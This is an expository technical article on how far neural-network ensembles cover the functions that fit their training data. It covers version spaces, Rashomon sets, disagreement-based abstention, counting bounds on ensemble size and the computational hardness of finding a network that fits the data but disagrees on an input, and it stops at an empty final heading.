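# How well neural network ensembles cover the functions that fit their training data

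## What would it mean for an ensemble to cover every function that fits the data?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. Usually, many functions match all the examples but give different answers on new inputs, and standard training returns one of them without any sign that others exist. A common remedy is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat an input as ambiguous when they disagree about it. This remedy depends on coverage, which is how well the ensemble represents the many functions that fit the data.

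Suppose that every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. The example adapts a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which most photographs follow this pattern and a network reduces its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the pattern perfect, so that a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both reach full accuracy in training. On a cow in a desert, one outputs "cow" and the other "camel". The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not under the conditions of use. Because it agrees with the intended feature in every example, the training set has a complete correlation, and more photographs of the same kind would not determine which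 feature a classifier should use.

### Functions that fit, and functions that nearly fit

The hypothesis class is the set of functions that a learning method could in principle output, for example all networks of one architecture. The version space is the part of that class that fits the training data without error. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which at least two functions in the version space give different answers. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, writes it for a version space $V$ as

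$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : \exists\, h_1, h_2 \in V \text{ such that } h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)\}.$$

What counts as covering every function that fits the data depends on the hypothesis class. If the class contained every possible function, every unseen input would be ambiguous, because for any answer at that input, some function in the class would fit the data and give that answer.

With noisy data, a demand for zero errors can leave the version space empty. Researchers then work with the Rashomon set, which holds every function in the class whose loss $L$ is within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

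$$R_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \leq L^{*} + \epsilon\}.$$

The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 compared equally good models to the witnesses in the film *Rashomon*, who give conflicting accounts. Definitions vary. Some authors measure the loss on the training data and others on held-out data, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the tolerance from a satisfactory reference model instead of the best one.

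In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same input. Their smallest example has 100 data points, 25 at each corner of a square, with diagonally opposite corners sharing a label. No straight line separates the labels, so the version space of linear classifiers is empty. The best lines classify 75 points correctly, and the example lists four of them. Any two of these lines disagree on 50 points, and any three disagree on 75 (counted from the paper's table). It takes all four to show that every one of the 100 predictions depends on the choice of line. On COMPAS, a real dataset used to predict reoffending, a linear model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, at least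 one competing model gave a different prediction from the best one.

Those figures come from an exact search over linear classifiers. For neural networks, the usual substitute is a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks of the same design trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that deep ensembles are mainly meant to improve accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness on unfamiliar inputs, rather than to explore the Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate name, the empirical Rashomon set, for the near-optimal models among those that someone has actually trained, so this set contains only models that the training procedure reaches.

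### What a learner could do with the whole version space

An older line of theory shows that full coverage would let a learner request fewer labels and bound its error. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) considers problems such as speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful but labelling them is laborious. Its rule is to request a label only if the input lies in the region of disagreement. Outside the region, all functions in the version space agree, and since the true function is one of them, the learner can infer the label. Inside it, any label eliminates at least one function. If a random input falls inside the region with probability $\alpha$, then no function in the version space has an error rate above $\alpha$, because every mistake is a disagreement with the true function.

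*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) applies a similar idea to deciding when a learner should answer. For each input, which an adversary may choose, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know". A single wrong answer fails the whole run. After each "I don't know", the learner sees the true label, and the number of these abstentions must stay below a fixed bound. For a finite hypothesis class $H$ and noise-free labels, a simple algorithm can keep the entire version space, answer when all remaining functions agree, and otherwise abstain and remove the functions that the revealed label contradicts. Every abstention removes at least one function, so there are at most $|H| - 1$ of them. Suppose the learner must predict whether a fight will break out among a group of patrons at a bar, where one of the ten patrons starts fights and another prevents them.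 There are 90 hypotheses about who is who, so the algorithm abstains at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group might abstain 1,024 times.

Li and colleagues also give an example of how a single well-fitting model can go wrong. An agent travels through a graph in which the cost of each edge is the dot product of a known vector and an unknown weight vector, whose true value is [1, 2, 0]. After one trip along the middle path, the agent has seen that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit both observations perfectly, but they lead the agent to estimate 13 for the middle path and 14 for the top path. It therefore takes the middle path forever, although the top path really costs 12. Infinitely many other weight vectors also fit the observations. All of the fitting vectors give [0, 1, 1] a cost of 2, because it is the difference of the two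 vectors already seen, but between them they give every possible cost to [0, 0, 1], an edge on the top path. An agent that considered all of them would have a reason to try the top path, and one trip would give it enough information to determine the weights.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved in 2010 that, among learners that never misclassify an input they choose to answer, the one that answers most often is the one that answers every input outside the region of disagreement and none inside it. If a learner answers inside the region, some function that fits all the data contradicts the answer, and that function may be the true one. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) restates the result, as does *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), which describes the condition for answering as unanimity among all classifiers correct so far.

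One of the two assumptions behind these guarantees is that the true function belongs to the hypothesis class. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) calls this a major limitation and studies a version that relaxes it. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) handles noisy data by having the learner answer only when all low-error functions agree, so that with high probability its answers match those of the best function in the class. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) extends the labelling rule in a similar way, using disagreements within a fully enumerated Rashomon set to measure uncertainty.

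The other assumption, which is harder to meet for neural networks, is access to the whole version space. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv remark that their rule requires an infinite number of functions to agree at every input. Cohn and colleagues had already faced this problem in 1994 and tried two substitutes. The naive one trains a single network and calls an input uncertain if the output lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This leaves out the differences among all the settings of the weights that fit the data. Because training also tends to draw sharp boundaries even where data are missing, the result is "a very small subset of the true region of uncertainty". In one test, the target consisted of two separate triangles, and the initial sample happened to contain no positive example from the right-hand one. Over the next ten rounds, the queries concentrated on the left triangle and missed the right one completely.

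Their better substitute used two networks that both fit the training data. One was also trained, at a lower learning rate, on random background points labelled negative, and the other on such points labelled positive. This pushed the first network towards the most specific concept that fits the data and the second towards the most general. The learner asked for labels where the two disagreed, and on the triangles it consistently did better than both random sampling and the naive method. The two networks are in effect an ensemble deliberately placed at opposite ends of the version space, whereas the members of a deep ensemble are not placed this way.

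### Disagreement is proof, unanimity is not

A finite ensemble whose members all fit the training data can understate the disagreement in the version space but cannot overstate it. If two members disagree on an input, then two functions in the version space disagree on it, so the input lies in the region of disagreement. If all members agree, the input may still lie in that region, because a function outside the ensemble may fit the data equally well and give another answer. Marx and colleagues make the same point about counting conflicts over sampled models, where the count may understate the multiplicity because the sample lacks some of the competitors. Every member must fit the data because one that misclassifies training examples can disagree with the others simply by being a worse model. For a Rashomon set, every member must instead stay within the tolerance.

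Cohn and colleagues observe that a learner only wastes some labels if it works with too large a region, but leaves part of the true region unexamined if it works with one that is too small. An ensemble always errs by making the region too small. A system that abstains only when the ensemble's members disagree therefore loses the guarantee of never being wrong, and its outputs don't reveal this.

Thresholds on a line, Hanneke's simplest example, make the size of the gap easy to compute. Each classifier outputs 0 below its threshold and 1 from the threshold upward. The training set has two points, 0.2 with label 0 and 0.6 with label 1. Every threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.6 fits, so the region of disagreement runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and has length 0.4. Suppose training produces five members with thresholds 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. They disagree only between 0.38 and 0.42, a tenth of the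 region. At 0.3 all five output 0, but a classifier with threshold 0.25 also fits the data and outputs 1 there. Adding a hundred members with thresholds between 0.38 and 0.42 would not widen the range where the ensemble disagrees. Five thresholds drawn uniformly at random from the version space would disagree over two thirds of the region on average, so in this example the clustering of the members limits coverage much more than their number does.

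### Three senses of coverage

Pointwise coverage is the share of the region of disagreement on which at least two ensemble members disagree. For an ensemble $E$ whose members all fit the data, and inputs drawn from the conditions of use,

$$\text{pointwise coverage} = \frac{\Pr[x \in \mathrm{DIS}(E)]}{\Pr[x \in \mathrm{DIS}(V)]}.$$

This is the sense that matters for deciding when to abstain, when to call in a human or which labels to buy. An experimenter can measure the numerator by running the ensemble on unlabelled inputs, but the denominator requires knowledge of the version space. A low rate of disagreement is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the problem has little ambiguity or that the ensemble misses most of the ambiguity.

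Only a few members are needed at any one input. Two are enough to show a disagreement, and *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) proves that a measure of the full spread of scores at an input needs at most as many models as there are classes, however large the Rashomon set. But different inputs may need different models. In the square of 100 points above, two of the four lines are enough to show that a given point is ambiguous, but it takes all four to show this for every point.

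Feature coverage is the share of the sufficient predictive features that at least one ensemble member relies on, where a sufficient feature is one that predicts the training labels by itself. In the cows and camels example, these features are the animal and the background. Feature coverage is the relevant sense for finding out whether a spurious feature could explain a model's accuracy, and for picking out the member that uses the intended feature. It can be high when pointwise coverage is low, and low when pointwise coverage is high. The five clustered thresholds have complete feature coverage, since the problem has only one feature, but a pointwise coverage of 10%. Conversely, Lee and colleagues imagine a function and an adversary that outputs its opposite on every target input, though both rely on the same features. Apicella and colleagues distinguish the number of near-optimal models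 from their conflicts in prediction and from their reliance on different evidence for the same prediction. Their experiments support the distinction, since larger empirical Rashomon sets did not necessarily bring more disagreement of either kind.

Functional coverage, the most demanding sense, is how close the nearest ensemble member comes to each function in the version space. A natural distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they differ. The worst case then has a practical reading. If no function in the version space is farther than $d$ from its nearest member, and the true function is in the version space, then some member has an error rate of at most $d$. Whoever plans to select one member and deploy it needs this number to be small. The thresholds show how little it has to do with pointwise coverage. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

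| Thresholds of the members | Pointwise coverage | Distance to the farthest function that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 10% | 0.18 |
| just above 0.20, and 0.60 | almost 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.24, 0.32, 0.40, 0.48, 0.56 | 80% | 0.04 |

The pair at the extremes detects nearly all of the ambiguity but is narrowly the worst of the three ensembles to choose a final model from.

The cow and camel example has the same gap. Lee and colleagues say that labeling one image, a cow in the desert, resolves the ambiguity, which is true if there are only two candidate classifiers. But suppose that a photograph has just two attributes, the animal and the background. The training data fix the answer for two of the four combinations, cows on grass and camels in the desert, so four functions fit. One follows the animal, one follows the background, one outputs "cow" if the animal is a cow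 or the background is grass, and one outputs "cow" only if both are true. An ensemble of the animal classifier and the background classifier disagrees on both unseen combinations and uses both features, so its pointwise and feature coverage are complete. Labeling the desert image "cow" eliminates the background classifier and leaves the ensemble with only the animal classifier. The third function also fits the new label, but it classifies a camel on grass as a cow.

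## How many functions fit the data, and how many members would cover them?

In the cow and camel example, two features that always agree in training leave four functions that fit. More features leave far more. Suppose that every photograph has $k$ features, each with the value 0 or 1, and that in training all $k$ features equal the label. Of the $2^k$ possible combinations of values, the training set contains only two, all zeros and all ones. A function that fits must give the right label on those two, but it may output either label on each of the other $2^k - 2$. The number of functions that fit is therefore

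$$2^{\,2^k - 2}.$$

| Features $k$ | Unseen combinations | Functions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 10 | 1,022 | about $4.5 \times 10^{307}$ |

Real datasets probably have more than two such features. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of image classifiers that must each rely on different features, and its experiments suggest that real vision datasets contain many more than two. Real features need not be binary or agree perfectly, so the formula does not give a count for any real dataset.

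The formula also assumes that a function gives the same output for any two photographs with the same feature values. Without that assumption, the count depends on the number of inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues note in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) that with $C$ classes and a test set $T$, there are $C^{|T|}$ ways to label the test set while fitting the training data. Their main experiments use the 128 strings of seven bits as inputs. After training on 64 of them, $2^{64}$ functions (about $2 \times 10^{19}$) still fit. A learner that picks one of these functions uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other 64 strings.

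### Covering every input and covering every function

Pointwise coverage of the unseen combinations takes few members. Suppose an ensemble has $k$ classifiers, each of which outputs the value of a different feature. Every unseen combination contains at least one 0 and at least one 1, so at least two of the classifiers disagree on it. This ensemble has complete pointwise and feature coverage.

Two members are enough for pointwise coverage alone. One outputs 1 only if all the features are 1, and the other outputs 1 if any feature is. Both fit the training data, and they give opposite answers on every unseen combination, so a user learns from their disagreement only that the combination did not occur in training. Two classifiers that gave opposite answers on every image outside the training set would be even less useful, since they would disagree on a new photograph of an ordinary cow on grass.

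The single-feature classifiers also flag every unseen combination, but their individual outputs show which features conflict. If $k = 5$ and someone labels a photograph whose features are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the label eliminates two or three of the five classifiers. At most three well-chosen labels are needed to narrow the five to one. With the pair of opposites, one label eliminates one member but gives no reason to trust the other on the remaining 29 combinations.

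Narrowing the five classifiers down to one helps only if the true function uses a single feature. Among all the functions that fit the data, the one farthest from the five classifiers outputs whichever value fewer of the features have on each unseen combination, for example 0 when three features are 1 and two are 0. Each classifier disagrees with this function on 20 of the 30 unseen combinations. So even when an ensemble has complete pointwise and feature coverage, every member can do worse than random guessing.

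A counting argument shows how many members it would take to come close to every function. Suppose the nearest member may differ from the true function on at most 3 of the 30 unseen combinations. The number of functions within that distance of any one member is

$$1 + \binom{30}{1} + \binom{30}{2} + \binom{30}{3} = 4{,}526.$$

Each member covers at most 4,526 functions, so an ensemble needs at least $2^{30}/4{,}526$ members, or more than 237,000, to cover all $2^{30}$. The actual number is higher because the members' neighbourhoods overlap.

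| Share of unseen combinations on which the nearest member may differ | Members needed for $k = 5$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | at least 1,398 |
| 10% | at least 237,239 |
| 0% | 1,073,741,824 |

Two opposite functions are enough for the 50% row, because any function that differs from one on more than half of the combinations differs from the other on fewer than half. For ten features and a tolerance of 10%, the minimum is more than $10^{163}$ members.

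### What an ensemble loses when it misses features

Suppose now that the members use only $s$ of the $k$ features. When those $s$ features all have the same value, every member receives the same feature values as in training, so every member that fits the data must output the matching label. This holds however the members combine the $s$ features and however many members there are. The $s$ features can agree in two ways, and the other $k - s$ features are free to take any values. After subtracting the two combinations from training, the number of unseen combinations on which the whole ensemble must agree is

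$$2 \cdot 2^{k-s} - 2 = 2^{k-s+1} - 2.$$

For $k = 5$ and $s = 2$, this is 14 of the 30 unseen combinations. If the intended feature is one of the three that the ensemble misses, the members all give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 14. The table gives the best pointwise coverage an ensemble can reach for $k = 5$ when all unseen combinations are equally common.

| Features used $s$ | Unseen combinations with forced agreement | Best pointwise coverage |
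|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0% |
| 2 | 14 | 53% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 93% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

The first few features bring most of the coverage in the table, but coverage in practice depends on which combinations occur. Suppose the five features are the animal, the colour of the ground, its texture, the plants and the light. In a photograph of a cow in a desert, all four background features indicate "camel" and only the animal indicates "cow". An ensemble that uses the four background features but misses the animal has 93% coverage by the table, but its members all output "camel" for this photograph, because it has one of the two combinations on which they must agree. If most of the unfamiliar photographs in use are of this kind, the ensemble's pointwise coverage is close to zero.

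### How many training runs it takes to find a feature

Independent training offers no direct control over which features the members use. If one run finds a given feature with probability $p$, and the runs differ only in their random seeds, then all $M$ runs miss it with probability $(1-p)^M$. To find it at least once with probability $c$, one needs

$$M \geq \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Chance $p$ that one run finds the feature | Chance that five runs find it | Runs for a 95% chance |
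|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 2,995 |

For small $p$, the number of runs needed is roughly $3/p$. If $p$ is zero, no number of runs is enough. $p$ can be close to zero when a simpler feature also predicts the labels.

Five ensemble members that all use the background are weak evidence that training rarely finds the animal. By the same formula, even if 45% of training runs found the animal, an ensemble of five would miss it about one time in twenty.

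Suppose each run ends up using exactly one of five features, all equally likely. Five runs then find all five features only 3.8% of the time, and finding them all takes 11.4 runs on average. The average is higher if some features are more likely than others.

Researchers rarely train enough networks to estimate $p$, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) did so for small transformers in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the networks from hundreds of seeds on addition problems of length up to 35 and tested them at length 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that did well on the longer problems and a cluster that did poorly. Single-layer networks of every width had perfect accuracy at the training lengths but never generalised to the longer problems, so their $p$ was effectively zero. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, and their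 share then rose gradually with depth.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In each of 80 runs, they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs failed to produce answers in the required format. At 10% the runs split into failures and successes, and above 20% all 80 scored around or above chance. With a model three times as large, all runs did so at 10%. These experiments measure whether a run acquires a skill, not which of several equally predictive features it uses. But they show that $p$ can depend heavily on the data and the size of the network, so an estimate from one setting may not apply to another.

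### Diverse members can all be no better than chance

Disagreement training is an alternative to more runs. It trains several predictors to fit the labelled data while giving different answers on unlabelled inputs from elsewhere. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that the members can differ greatly from one another without any of them being close to the truth. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) For $n$ unlabelled points with two possible labels, there can be $2n - 1$ hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the points and none is right on more than half.

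The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. For $n = 4$, one such matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let each row stand for a hypothesis, with a plus where it labels a point correctly and a minus where it does not. With only two labels, two hypotheses agree on a point exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so any two rows agree on half of the points. Now add the negative of every row, which gives $2n$ hypotheses. A row and its own negative agree nowhere, and every other pair still agrees on exactly half. The row of all pluses is the true labelling. Every other row matches it in at most half of the columns, so every other hypothesis is right on at most half of the points. Removing the true labelling leaves $2n - 1$ hypotheses,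 seven in this case:

| Hypothesis | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | right | wrong | 50% |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0% |
| E | wrong | right | wrong | right | 50% |
| F | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| G | wrong | right | right | wrong | 50% |

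The argument works for any true labels, because the signs indicate only whether a prediction is correct. It also requires that, for each of these ways of labeling the new points, the class contains a function that labels them that way and fits the training data.

Benoit and colleagues state the result for any number of points, but the construction needs a Hadamard matrix of size $n$. The statement is false for three points, where at most four labellings can differ from one another on two or more points, and one of those four must be the true labelling. A Hadamard matrix does exist for every power of two, because one can be doubled in size by writing it twice side by side, then repeating the pair underneath with the signs of the right-hand copy reversed. So with 1,024 unlabelled points, 2,047 hypotheses can be mutually diverse and all useless.

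Such a bad set is possible, but actual training may well avoid it. Hypotheses chosen without regard to the truth, however, do only a little better than the worst case. Among 2,047 random labellings of 1,024 points, the best is right on about 55% of the points. In practice, researchers often train only two hypotheses and find that one of them does well. Benoit and colleagues conclude that such hypotheses must be both diverse and biased towards functions that generalise. Their experiments fit this view, since training more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

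### Restricting the class or weighting its functions

An ensemble of practical size can therefore cover the alternatives only if we assume something about the true function. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes two kinds of assumption, or bias. A restriction bias excludes some functions from the class, while a preference bias keeps all of them but favours some, as when a learner prefers small decision trees to large ones.

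Restricting the class can reduce the number of alternatives enormously. For five features that always agree in training:

| Functions allowed | Number that fit |
|---|---|
| The value of a single feature | 5 |
| 1 if every feature in some chosen set is 1, otherwise 0 | 31 |
| Any function whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when a feature rises from 0 to 1 | 7,579 |
| Any function of the five features | 1,073,741,824 |

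The region of disagreement is the same for all four classes in the table, because each contains the five single-feature classifiers, which already disagree on all 30 unseen combinations. The choice of class does greatly affect functional coverage, since five members are enough to cover the smallest class completely but complete coverage of the largest is infeasible. The drawback of a small class is that it may not contain the true function.

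Neural networks can represent almost any function, so assuming that the function is one they can represent rules out very little. It is more useful to assume that some functions are more likely than others. One way to express this is a prior, which gives each function a probability before any data arrive. Functional coverage is then the probability that a function lies close to some ensemble member, given that it fits the data. An ensemble can have high coverage while missing almost all of the functions that fit, provided that those it misses have little total probability.

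Networks have their own prior, which is the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function. In the seven-bit experiments, Mingard and colleagues found that this probability varies over about 38 orders of magnitude and falls exponentially as functions become more complex. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of the work, reports that this growth exactly cancels the fall in probability. To a first approximation, training reaches each function that fits the data as often as the prior predicts.

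The network's own prior is convenient to sample from but a poor standard for judging coverage. Suppose only two functions have appreciable probability given the data, 0.99 for one that uses the background and 0.01 for one that uses the animal. An ensemble of five independent runs covers more than 99% of the probability on average, yet 95% of such ensembles contain no member that uses the animal. To reveal this failure, a measure of coverage must weight functions according to which ones could be true under the conditions of use, and setting those weights requires knowledge about the task.

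## Can one compute whether any network that fits the data would disagree on an input?

Independent training runs can miss functions that fit the data perfectly. A more direct approach is to take a single input and search for a function that fits the training data but gives that input a different label. If the search is exact, its result does not depend on which functions training usually finds.

### The two-label test

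Let $S$ be the training set and $H$ the hypothesis class, and suppose there are only two labels, 0 and 1. Then

$$x \in \mathrm{DIS}(V) \iff \text{some } h_0 \in H \text{ fits } S \cup \{(x,0)\} \text{ and some } h_1 \in H \text{ fits } S \cup \{(x,1)\}.$$

Both $h_0$ and $h_1$ fit $S$, so they belong to the version space, and they disagree on $x$. Conversely, any two members of the version space that disagree on $x$ can serve as $h_0$ and $h_1$. Anyone who already has a network that fits $S$ needs only one more fit, because that network already gives $x$ one of the two labels.

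In the earlier example of thresholds on a line, 0.2 has label 0, 0.6 has label 1, and the trained threshold is 0.4. To check whether any threshold that fits these points disagrees with the trained one at a new input, one can add that input with the opposite label and fit once more. The trained threshold outputs 0 at 0.3. When 0.3 is added with label 1, thresholds such as 0.25 fit all three points, so 0.3 is ambiguous. At 0.7 the trained threshold outputs 1, and no threshold can output 0 there and still output 1 at 0.6, so 0.7 is not ambiguous.

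With noisy data, the test compares training errors. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, use a version with two steps. They train a classifier $\hat h$ with the lowest possible error on $S$, then train $\hat h'_x$ with the lowest error among classifiers that give $x$ the other label. For the Rashomon set $R_\tau$, with training error as the loss,

$$x \in \mathrm{DIS}(R_\tau) \iff \mathrm{err}(\hat h'_x, S) - \mathrm{err}(\hat h, S) \leq \tau.$$

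If every classifier that gives $x$ the other label has a much higher training error, all the good classifiers agree on $x$. In the square of 100 points from the first section, every prediction depends on which of the best lines one picks, so the difference in training error is zero everywhere and the test flags all 100 points even at $\tau = 0$.

An ordinary training method can handle the constraint if it minimises the number of errors exactly. With $n$ training examples, one adds $n + 1$ copies of $x$ with the other label, so that getting $x$ wrong adds more errors than getting every original example wrong.

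Zhang and Chaudhuri use the test to apply Cohn and colleagues' labelling rule to noisy data. They set the tolerance $\tau$ large enough that the best classifier in the class almost certainly stays within it. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also note the reduction to one constrained fit, which they say is difficult to solve but could be estimated with heuristics.

### Finding a dissenter is as hard as exact training

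Suppose a procedure takes a training set, a network that fits it and an input $x$. It returns a network that also fits the training set but gives $x$ the other label, or it reports that none exists. Such a procedure could train a network on $n$ examples as follows:

1. Start with any network and an empty training set, which every network fits.
2. Take the next example. If the current network labels it correctly, add the example to the set and keep the network.
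3. Otherwise, ask the procedure for a dissenter on this example. With only two labels, a dissenter must output the correct one. It becomes the current network, and the example joins the set.
4. If the procedure reports that no dissenter exists, stop. Every function that fits the earlier examples gets this one wrong, so no function in the class fits all $n$.

This takes at most $n$ calls. Conversely, an exact training method finds a dissenter in one run by training on $S$ plus $x$ with the other label. So neither problem can be much easier than the other.

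A procedure that returns only yes or no cannot replace the search in these steps. After a "yes", the current network is still wrong on the new example, and the procedure has not provided a better one to continue with.

The yes-or-no question is nevertheless hard when no fitting network is given. Suppose $S$ contains both labels. Give the networks one extra input, connected to every unit in the first layer, and set it to 0 in all training examples. Let $x$ be 1 in the extra position and 0 everywhere else. The extra weights have no effect on the training examples, but they can make the first layer respond to $x$ exactly as it responds to any chosen training example. So if some network fits $S$, suitable extra weights can give $x$ either label, and $x$ is in the region of disagreement. If no network fits $S$, the version space is empty and so is the region. Deciding whether $x$ is in the region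 is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether any network fits $S$. Neither argument covers the case where a fitting network is given and only a yes-or-no answer is required.

### How hard is exact training?

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also in NP.

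Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds lets a three-unit network fit all the labelled examples. The network has two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and the number of inputs may grow. Because the network outputs one of two labels, the steps above apply, and a fast, exact method for finding networks that fit the data but disagree on an input would imply P = NP.

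Later theorems concern networks with numerical outputs and use a complexity class called ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. It contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*). Exact training has this form, with the weights as the unknowns. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally consider it unlikely that NP and ∃ℝ are equal, but nobody has ruled it out.

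Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that exact training is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ. This holds even with one hidden layer, three outputs, data consisting of zeros and ones, and units that output their weighted sums unchanged. However, they made training difficult by choosing which units to connect, and the same instances would be easy with all connections present.

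*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed this limitation. Its networks have two inputs, two outputs and one fully connected hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The result holds even when the training error must be zero and the data has only 13 different labels. Some whole-number datasets can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, so no solution can be written out in finitely many digits. With one output instead of two, the problem is NP-complete.

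Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that one output and two inputs are enough for NP-hardness. Combined with earlier results that they cite, this gives a fairly complete picture of how the difficulty of reaching zero error depends on the number $k$ of hidden ReLUs, the number $d$ of inputs and the number $n$ of examples:

| Hidden ReLUs | Inputs | Exact fit with one output |
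|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number | polynomial time |
| a fixed number, 2 or more | may grow | NP-hard |
| a fixed number | a fixed number | polynomial time, but with a factor of $n^{dk}$ |
| may grow, but fewer than $n$ | 2 | NP-hard |
| at least $n$ | any number | always exists, unless identical inputs have different labels |

Polynomial time can still be far too long. With 100 examples, two inputs and ten hidden units, $n^{dk}$ is $10^{40}$.

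For numerical outputs, the step-by-step argument needs a slightly stronger procedure that lets the user specify the value a dissenter should output, because a dissenter might output any value other than the current one.

These theorems all concern the worst case. They are proved using training sets built to encode other hard problems, such as logic puzzles in which exactly one of three statements must be true. A method could fail on those datasets and still succeed on nearly every set of photographs. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that specialised heuristics work well in practice on another ∃ℝ-complete problem, placing guards in an art gallery. They also note that gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, works with millions of neurons, though generally without any guarantee. Abrahamsen and colleagues take their result as a sign that the problem is difficult in practice,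 but they do not know whether getting within a small error of the optimum is also hard.

### Large networks can give a new input any label

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where the exact answer is easy to find but useless. If a class can fit every labelling of the training inputs plus any new input $x$, both fits in the two-label test always succeed, so the region of disagreement contains every input outside the training set.

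Consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs whose output is a score, with positive scores meaning "cow" and negative ones "camel". Suppose one of them fits the data, and let $x$ be a new photograph. Choose a direction $w$ in which no training input has the same position as $x$, and write $u = w \cdot (z - x)$ for the position of an input $z$ relative to $x$. Three extra hidden units can compute the function

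$$b(z) = \frac{[u+\delta]_+ - 2[u]_+ + [u-\delta]_+}{\delta}, \qquad [u]_+ = \max(0,u).$$

This is a narrow ridge that equals 1 at $x$ and 0 wherever $u$ is at least $\delta$ away from zero. If $\delta$ is small enough, every training input lies off the ridge. Adding a large positive or negative multiple of $b$ to the score gives $x$ either label without changing the output on any training example.

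So if the smallest network that fits the data has $k$ hidden units, then with $k + 3$ units every new input is ambiguous. For these networks, the answer to the exact question can differ between new inputs only if the size limit is at most $k + 2$ units. Finding $k$ is itself a hard problem by the theorems above.

Practical networks have a lot of spare capacity. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and standard image networks still reached zero training error. Such a network could almost certainly also fit one more photograph, even an ordinary one of a cow on grass, whatever label it was given.

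If nearly every input is in the region of disagreement, an ensemble with complete pointwise coverage must disagree on nearly every input, and a system that abstains when the ensemble disagrees would almost never answer. An ensemble can therefore be useful only if its coverage of this version space is low. A useful measure of coverage has to use a smaller class of functions.

### Restrictions that make the question meaningful

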